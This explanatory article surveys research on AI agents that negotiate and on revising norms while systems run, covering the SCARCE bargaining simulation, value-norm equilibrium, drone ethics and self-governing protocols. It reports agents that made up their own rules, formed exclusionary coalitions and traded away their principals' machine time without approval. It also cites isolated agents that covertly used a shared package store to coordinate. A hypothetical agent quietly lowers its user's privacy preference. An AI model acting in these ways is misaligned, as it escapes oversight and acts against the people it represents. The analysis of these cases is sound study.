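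The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten of the debates. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' views and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on it. Two of the methods show the trade-off that Low and colleagues describe:

| Method | Agents who preferred it to a simple summary (GPT / Claude as judge) | Ease of acting on it (GPT / Claude as judge) |
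|---|---|---|
| The site's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One prompt asking for a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

According to Low and colleagues, a statement that everyone recognises as their own tends to be vague, and a more specific one loses support. The GPT model's judgements clearly support this, but in the Claude model's judgement, the specific statement represented the agents almost as well as the vague one and was much more useful. Asking the users themselves would better show how much support a specific statement loses.

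### Agents that make their own rules

The agents in *SCARCE* (October 2026) had no human users to represent. In this simulation, five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. They needed to run the copy to learn what it did, but they shared a machine that only one of them could use at a time. In the basic version, each agent had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits for bidding. Time spent waiting for the machine counted towards the deadline, but time spent bargaining did not.

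Before each turn on the machine, the agents stated which place in the queue they wanted, for how long, and how much they would bid. They gave reasons, could exchange private messages, and then voted on the order. They worked on up to four tasks in a row and could carry notes from one to the next.

The researchers told the agents to treat the bids as the main criterion, but the agents added rules of their own. For example, one agent proposed breaking ties by task number because every agent could apply this rule without further discussion, and another agent later cited it as the established rule. Some pairs agreed to take turns going first. The table shows the percentage of bargaining rounds in which such behaviour occurred for five of the eight models. Three language models classified the behaviour, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also in the table.

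| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the shortest job go first | 44 | 32 | 26 | 41 | 14 |
| Returning favours | 19 | 13 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Forming coalitions | 14 | 10 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Protecting a reputation | 30 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Making rules for later rounds | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Newer and larger models formed lasting relationships, while older and smaller ones mostly used standard scheduling rules. These relationships depended on memory. When the researchers removed it from GLM-5.3, its agents stopped returning favours and forming coalitions.

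It is not known whether these rules helped the agents finish their programs. The researchers measured things like an agent's place in the queue and have not yet compared the agents' rules with a central scheduler. Some arrangements also collapsed into bidding wars towards the end of a run.

In a test with GLM-5.3, one agent started with 500 more credits than the others but lost its advantage as its budget shrank. It came first in 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third. With some other models, the richer agent kept its advantage.

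Agents sometimes gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier deal. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". An agent that does this gives up its principal's time on the machine to keep a promise the principal never approved, though the same choice would be admirable in a person bargaining for herself. Agents occasionally formed coalitions that kept others from getting a slot. An arrangement to take turns can resemble *bid rotation*, in which companies secretly agree whose turn it is to win a contract. If cheaper models cannot join such arrangements, their users may have to wait longer without knowing why.

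Similar behaviour has occurred outside the simulation. *SCARCE* cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and they pressed each other to keep earlier commitments.

### Commitments based on values

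The agents in *SCARCE* made promises about a particular queue. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes commitments to values, which would also cover situations the parties never discussed. Earlier researchers suggested that agents reveal their source code or their scores for every outcome, but this works only for fairly simple software. An agent that knows the other side's values could also search for new options that serve both sides. Under the proposal, agents would check whether an agreement benefits them and whether they could justify it to each party and to the institutions that would enforce it.

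This is a proposal, with no test behind it. One question it leaves open is how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose the government agency's agent says it is committed to patients' privacy and asks the hospital for wider access to records in return. If the claim is true, the deal is worth 3 points to the hospital, and if it is false, the deal costs the hospital 6. If a share `p` of such claims are true, accepting is worth

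`3p − 6(1 − p)`

This is positive only if more than two-thirds of the claims are true. But an insincere agent can make the claim as easily as a sincere one, so the hospital can't treat the claim as evidence of sincerity.

Penalties can make the claim more informative. If the agency gains 4 points from each false claim and audits catch half of such claims, a penalty of more than 8 points makes lying unprofitable. The agency has to be liable for the penalty, since fining software would achieve nothing. A good reputation could also be worth protecting, as it was for some agents in *SCARCE*, but only if the agency cannot replace a distrusted agent with a new one under another name.

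As with people, an agent's conduct is easier to audit than its values. An auditor can check, for example, whether the agent has ever invented a rival offer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate those standards. For an agent that bargains on someone's behalf, the standards would have to cover what it may conceal and which promises it may make without asking. The hospital and the agency would need to settle these questions themselves before sending their agents to negotiate.

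## Renegotiating norms while the system runs

Suppose the hospital and the agency agree that one officer may read a patient's record in a documented security case. Two years later, everyone may still be following the agreement, but they would not make the same one again. Several of the people who negotiated it have left. The hospital has bought a program that summarises a patient's whole history on one screen, so reading a record reveals far more than the negotiators had in mind. A court has narrowed the meaning of a security case, and a leak at another hospital has made patients more worried about privacy.

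An expiry date, like the one in the Hollywood writers' contract, helps with changes that can wait until the contract ends. But an artificial agent that adapts every day can depart from what the parties wanted long before then, so researchers have looked for ways to revise norms while the system runs.

### When norms and values drift apart

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) say that a system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms fit its members' values, so people can follow the rules without acting against what they care about. A rough fit is usually enough, and some disobedience can be healthy.

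The fit can be poor from the start, because members rank values differently or because the norms reflect only some members' values. People may also discover what they value only when they have to act on it. Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish six kinds of misalignment, with examples from vaccination and a pandemic:

| What does not fit | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's actions and her own values | She gets vaccinated although her religious principles oppose it |
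| A person's actions and a norm | He does not wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement remains after the pandemic has ended |
| A norm and most people's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

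An organisation that measured only compliance would notice the second and last kinds but could miss the others. The lung patient's colleagues, for example, may be obeying every rule. It also couldn't tell from compliance figures whether people accept a norm or merely fear the penalty.

The model includes two ways to restore the fit. In *norm revision*, the organisation works out which norm is causing trouble, generates possible changes, has people deliberate on them and introduces one. In *value reflection*, a member reconsiders how she ranks her values or how strongly she holds them, or becomes aware of a preference she had never put into words. Ajmeri and colleagues want both because an organisation that only revised its norms might change them to meet every passing demand. If its members never reconsidered their values, it would need increasingly rigid or complicated rules to deal with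 their differences.

They also propose two *tipping points*. At the first, a shift in values leads to a change in norms. For example, patients might lose so much confidence in the hospital's privacy rules that they stop telling physicians about sensitive conditions, and the hospital has to revise the rules. At the second, a norm changes values. Nurses who once logged out of shared computers to avoid a reprimand might come to do so because they think it is right.

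Nobody yet knows how to locate these points. Ajmeri and colleagues presented their model in a conference track for speculative ideas, as a research agenda with six open challenges, and have not built or tested a system. Formal models are among the things they ask other researchers to develop, although the terms "equilibrium" and "tipping point" may suggest that equations already exist.

### When reflection becomes manipulation

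The most delicate part of the agenda is the proposal to guide a system by influencing its members' values. Ajmeri and colleagues describe reflection as internal to each member and want it to be transparent and to respect people's autonomy. But they also suggest steering a system towards a point where most members internalise its norms, if that is desirable, which someone has to decide.

"Negotiating the design, norms and values of sociotechnical systems" proposes that organisations track misalignment with numerical indices. Such an index would improve if a hospital changed a rule that nurses object to, but also if it talked the nurses out of their objection or if they resigned. Managers whose success depends on the index have a reason to choose the easiest of these, which may well be one that leaves the rule in place.

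Suppose a nurse has overridden a privacy warning forty times in a month. A program shows her the figure and asks whether the warning is badly designed or she has become careless. The question helps her think, whatever she answers. It becomes manipulative if the hospital wants a particular answer and hides this, for instance by having the program show her only cases in which the warning delayed treatment. One test is whether the prompt would still work if she knew why the hospital had sent it. The hospital should also have to reconsider the rule if she still objects to it after thinking it over.

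Software agents can cause a problem that is harder to notice. In the model, an agent represents its principal's values and may re-evaluate them when it repeatedly finds no course of action that satisfies both the values and the norms, asking the principal "when necessary". Suppose a patient's agent cannot find a clinic that accepts her conditions, so it lowers her weight on privacy from 0.6 to 0.4. If it does this without asking her, it has made a concession on her behalf and recorded it as a change in her values, even though she never reconsidered them.

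### How much misalignment should trigger a revision

Ajmeri and colleagues warn that a system can adapt too slowly or too quickly. People stop trusting norms that lag behind events, and they can't coordinate if norms keep changing.

An invented example shows how this depends on the trigger for a revision. Suppose a hospital restricts access to records but lets physicians override the restriction when they think it is urgent. It revises the rule after any month with too many overrides. Physicians make 100 requests a month. While the rule suits their work, they override it in 5 per cent of requests on average. Once new treatments have made the rule outdated, they override it in 12 per cent. The monthly count varies by chance, so a single month does not reveal which situation the hospital is in. If each request is independent of the others, three possible thresholds lead to these results:

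| The hospital revises the rule after | Chance of a revision each month if the rule is sound | Chance of a revision each month if it is outdated |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 overrides | 23% | 96% |
| More than 10 overrides | 1% | 67% |
| More than 20 overrides | Almost 0% | 0.7% |

With the lowest threshold, the hospital would change a sound rule almost three times a year, and staff would struggle to remember which version applies. With the highest, an outdated rule would stay in force for more than eleven years on average. With the middle threshold, the hospital would catch an outdated rule after a month or two and seldom change a sound one.

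The hospital could also keep the lowest threshold but require two such months in a row. The chance that a given pair of months triggers a needless revision would then be about 5 per cent, and the chance that it triggers a needed one would still be 93 per cent. However, an outdated rule would stay in place for at least one extra month.

The hospital would not know the two averages in advance. A single count can also hide a problem that affects few people. Suppose emergency physicians make 10 of the 100 requests and override the rule in 8 of them, while other staff override it in 2 of their 90. The total is 10, so the middle threshold does not trigger a revision, even though the rule hardly works in emergencies. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore call for indices that take minorities into account.

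Patients have a worse problem. They don't make requests, so they have nothing to override, and their unhappiness with the rule doesn't change the count. The hospital would need another trigger for them, such as the number of complaints. Parties who can override the rule might also do so deliberately to force a revision. Ajmeri and colleagues would even encourage low-risk violations to test a norm, provided people justify them. A hospital that adopted this idea would have to read the justifications as well as count the violations.

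### A drone with fixed limits and negotiable preferences

A machine in the field may need to adjust within minutes, too soon for people to meet and revise its rules. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* proposes that such machines negotiate over people's ethical preferences while they run. It builds on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard ethics*, the limits set by law and safety requirements, and *soft ethics*, the choices that remain within those limits.

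Under this proposal, designers leave the soft choices open and write *meta-requirements*, rules for how the system learns people's preferences, detects conflicts and updates its behaviour. The running example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules limit where it may fly, but the parties can negotiate over the quality of its data, the disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people nearby.

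The details of this example are invented, because the paper does not work through a complete negotiation about the drone. Suppose the drone's operator, a conservation agency and village residents have agreed on daily flights over a lake. The meta-requirements let any of them reopen the flight plan when conditions change. A new plan needs the consent of all three and lapses at the end of the season. Until they agree on one, the drone flies only weekly.

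In April, the drone's camera detects birds nesting along its route, and the conservation agency reopens the plan. The software generates alternatives, and each party scores them from 0 to 10:

| Flight plan | Operator | Conservation agency | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan: daily at 60 metres | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Daily at 150 metres | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Every second day at 100 metres, with houses blurred | 6 | 7 | 8 |
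| No flights until July | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No agreement: weekly at 100 metres | 4 | 6 | 6 |

If the law forbids drones to fly above 120 metres, the software removes the second plan before the negotiation starts. The agency and the residents reject the current plan because they would rather have weekly flights, and the operator rejects a complete stop. That leaves flights every second day, which all three prefer to no agreement.

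All three parties would have preferred the plan that the software removed. But the height limit protects people in other aircraft, who have no part in the negotiation, so the parties should not be able to waive it. This is a good reason to make some limits non-negotiable, even when they leave every negotiator worse off.

Some legal limits are harder to program than a maximum height. European data protection law, for example, allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. A drone can measure its height, but someone has to judge whether pictures of people's gardens are necessary for monitoring a lake. If the operator's engineers make that judgement when they write the software, they decide part of the dispute before the residents can negotiate.

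The parties cannot change the limits, but lawmakers can. If they lowered the maximum height to 90 metres, both the new plan and the weekly flights at 100 metres would become illegal, so the designers would need to have planned for grounding the drone.

The paper also asks how a system can update preferences from feedback without letting people manipulate it or violating their privacy. Preventing manipulation can conflict with protecting privacy. One resident might send a hundred complaints under different names, and the operator would have to find out who is complaining to detect this. The paper leaves such problems as research questions and does not propose a concrete solution. Building and testing one is left to planned future work, using simulations, case studies and user studies.

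### Protocols for changing the rules

Computer scientists have already built some of the parts such a system would need. Alexander Artikis developed an infrastructure that lets software agents change their rules while the system is running. An *object protocol* governs the agents' everyday business, but at any point they can start a *meta-protocol* to decide whether to add, delete or replace a rule. People do something similar when they interrupt a debate to argue about its rules.

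Suppose the hospital's object protocol gives the legal department two days to answer a request for records. If the department wants three days, it proposes the change, and the parties vote on it under the meta-protocol. If the proposal passes, the software applies the new deadline. The parties can also negotiate the voting rule at the next level up.

This flexibility can be dangerous for a minority. Suppose every change to the access rules requires unanimity, but a majority can change the voting rule. The administration and the agency could first vote to replace unanimity with majority rule and then outvote the legal department on everything else. The department's veto is secure only if removing it also requires the department's consent.

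Artikis treats each possible set of rules as a point in a space and measures the distance between points. A proposal can then be evaluated by its distance from the current rules and its expected effect on how well the system works. If a hospital has ten adjustable rules, for example, the distance could be the number of rules that a proposal changes. The hospital might allow at most two changes per vote so that staff can keep up. Replacing all ten rules would still be possible, but it would take at least five votes.

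### Ostrom's principles in software

Artikis also worked with Jeremy Pitt and Julia Schaumeier on which rules a self-governing system should have in the first place. They drew on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage *common-pool resources* such as irrigation water. Many people can use such a resource, but whatever one takes is no longer available to the others.

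Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that isolated, anonymous participants in laboratory experiments take too much from a shared resource. When they can talk to each other, they take less and earn more together, even though standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement makes no difference. Field studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

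Ostrom identified eight principles common to communities whose arrangements had lasted. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of them into formal rules that a computer can run:

- The group defines who may use the resource.
- The rules for using it suit local conditions.
- The people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
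- The people who monitor its use are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
- Members have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.

The other two principles are that outside authorities respect the group's right to govern itself, and that larger systems consist of smaller self-governing ones.

The formal rules specify how each event changes what members may do. Suppose five research groups in a hospital share a computer, and each may use it for 20 hours a week. One group uses 30 hours. The program records the violation and issues a warning, and after a second violation it suspends the group for a week. The group can appeal, or it can propose that the members replace equal shares with shares based on need. If they vote for this, the program allocates the hours by need starting the following week.

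Pitt and colleagues designed their approach for systems without central control, in which some members make mistakes and others cheat. They argue that in such systems a lasting arrangement matters more than an optimal distribution. That is sensible for a shared computer, because the groups lose more if the arrangement collapses than if it wastes a few hours. Durability is a weaker argument for rules on patients' records, since a hospital can keep an unfair rule for decades if the patients have no vote. Unlike water, a record is also not used up when someone reads it. Any harm from reading it falls on the patient, who may not be among the members who monitor the system.

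The principle of self-government also conflicts with the drone's fixed limits. The operator, the agency and the residents could let the drone fly at 150 metres if no outside authority could overrule them. A compromise is to let them write their own rules within limits that protect everyone else.

### Revising norms from observed behaviour

A new rule must be proposed before anyone can vote on it. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that generates proposals from records of behaviour. It works with prohibitions that have a condition and a deadline. For example, a vehicle that reaches the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

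The program receives a record of each vehicle's trip, which someone has marked as good or bad. It does not receive the reason for the mark. Ideally, the norm would forbid all the bad trips and none of the good ones. The norm's *accuracy* is the share of trips it classifies correctly. If it allows five of six good trips and forbids one of four bad ones, its accuracy is 60 per cent.

The program can revise a norm by weakening it so that it forbids fewer trips, strengthening it so that it forbids more, or altering it, which can allow some trips it used to forbid and forbid some it used to allow. It generates candidates from the recorded trips, such as by changing the speed limit or the stretch of road the norm covers, and selects the most accurate one. It does not check every possible norm because there are too many.

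Dell'Anna and colleagues tested this in 100 traffic simulations. In each, 1,500 cars and trucks drove along ten kilometres of highway under a randomly chosen speed norm. Three-quarters of the drivers always complied, and the rest ignored the norm. A trip was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. The table shows the average accuracy before and after the program altered the norms.

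| Trips used to measure accuracy | Original norm | Altered norm |
|---|---|---|
| The trips that the program used for the revision | 54% | 78% |
| Other trips from the same simulations | 53% | 78% |
| Trips from a new simulation without a speed norm | 50% | 59% |

The original norms were only slightly more accurate than a norm that forbade nothing, since 52.5 per cent of the trips were good on average. Strengthening alone raised the accuracy to 75 per cent, and weakening alone raised it to only 56 per cent, because most of the random norms were too lenient.

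The last row is the most relevant to a real revision. People behave differently under different norms, so records collected under the old norm may be a poor guide to behavior under a new one. The program's advantage shrank from 24 percentage points to 9 when the trips came from different conditions. The researchers measured accuracy on recorded trips and did not measure whether traffic became faster or cleaner under the revised norms.

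They describe a case in which the records would mislead the program. Suppose the speed limit is so low that it causes a traffic jam. Every driver obeys it, and every trip is bad because it takes too long. The records contain only bad trips that the norm allows, so the program makes the norm stricter, when the solution is to let people drive faster. The program would need records from periods with a higher limit or none to discover this. A hospital could try a different access rule on one ward for a month, although the patients there might reasonably ask why the hospital chose them.

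The marks also determine which values count. A hospital that marked cases as good whenever treatment started quickly would teach the program to remove any privacy rule that causes delays. Ajmeri and colleagues criticise existing methods for often revising norms based on compliance and effectiveness rather than members' values.

In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz leave the norms unchanged and revise the fines for violating them. Their program learns from experience how likely the system is to meet its objectives when drivers obey or violate each norm in conditions such as heavy traffic or a nearby obstacle. If the probability of meeting the objectives falls below a level the designer set, the program revises the fines. It may lower a fine, because a norm can be harmful if everybody obeys it.

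They tested six strategies on a simulated ring road with one norm on speed and another on the distance between cars. In each of 12 experiments, the program searched among 256 combinations of fines and traffic conditions. The best strategy averaged about six revisions to find an acceptable combination, while the weakest averaged as many as 52 in one experiment. Six revisions is fast for a simulation, but real drivers could find that many changes to the fines hard to follow.

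The program also had an accurate estimate of how much each type of driver would pay to break each norm. Real drivers would have a reason to understate this amount. If they did so for speeding, the program would set too small a fine, and they could pay it and keep speeding.
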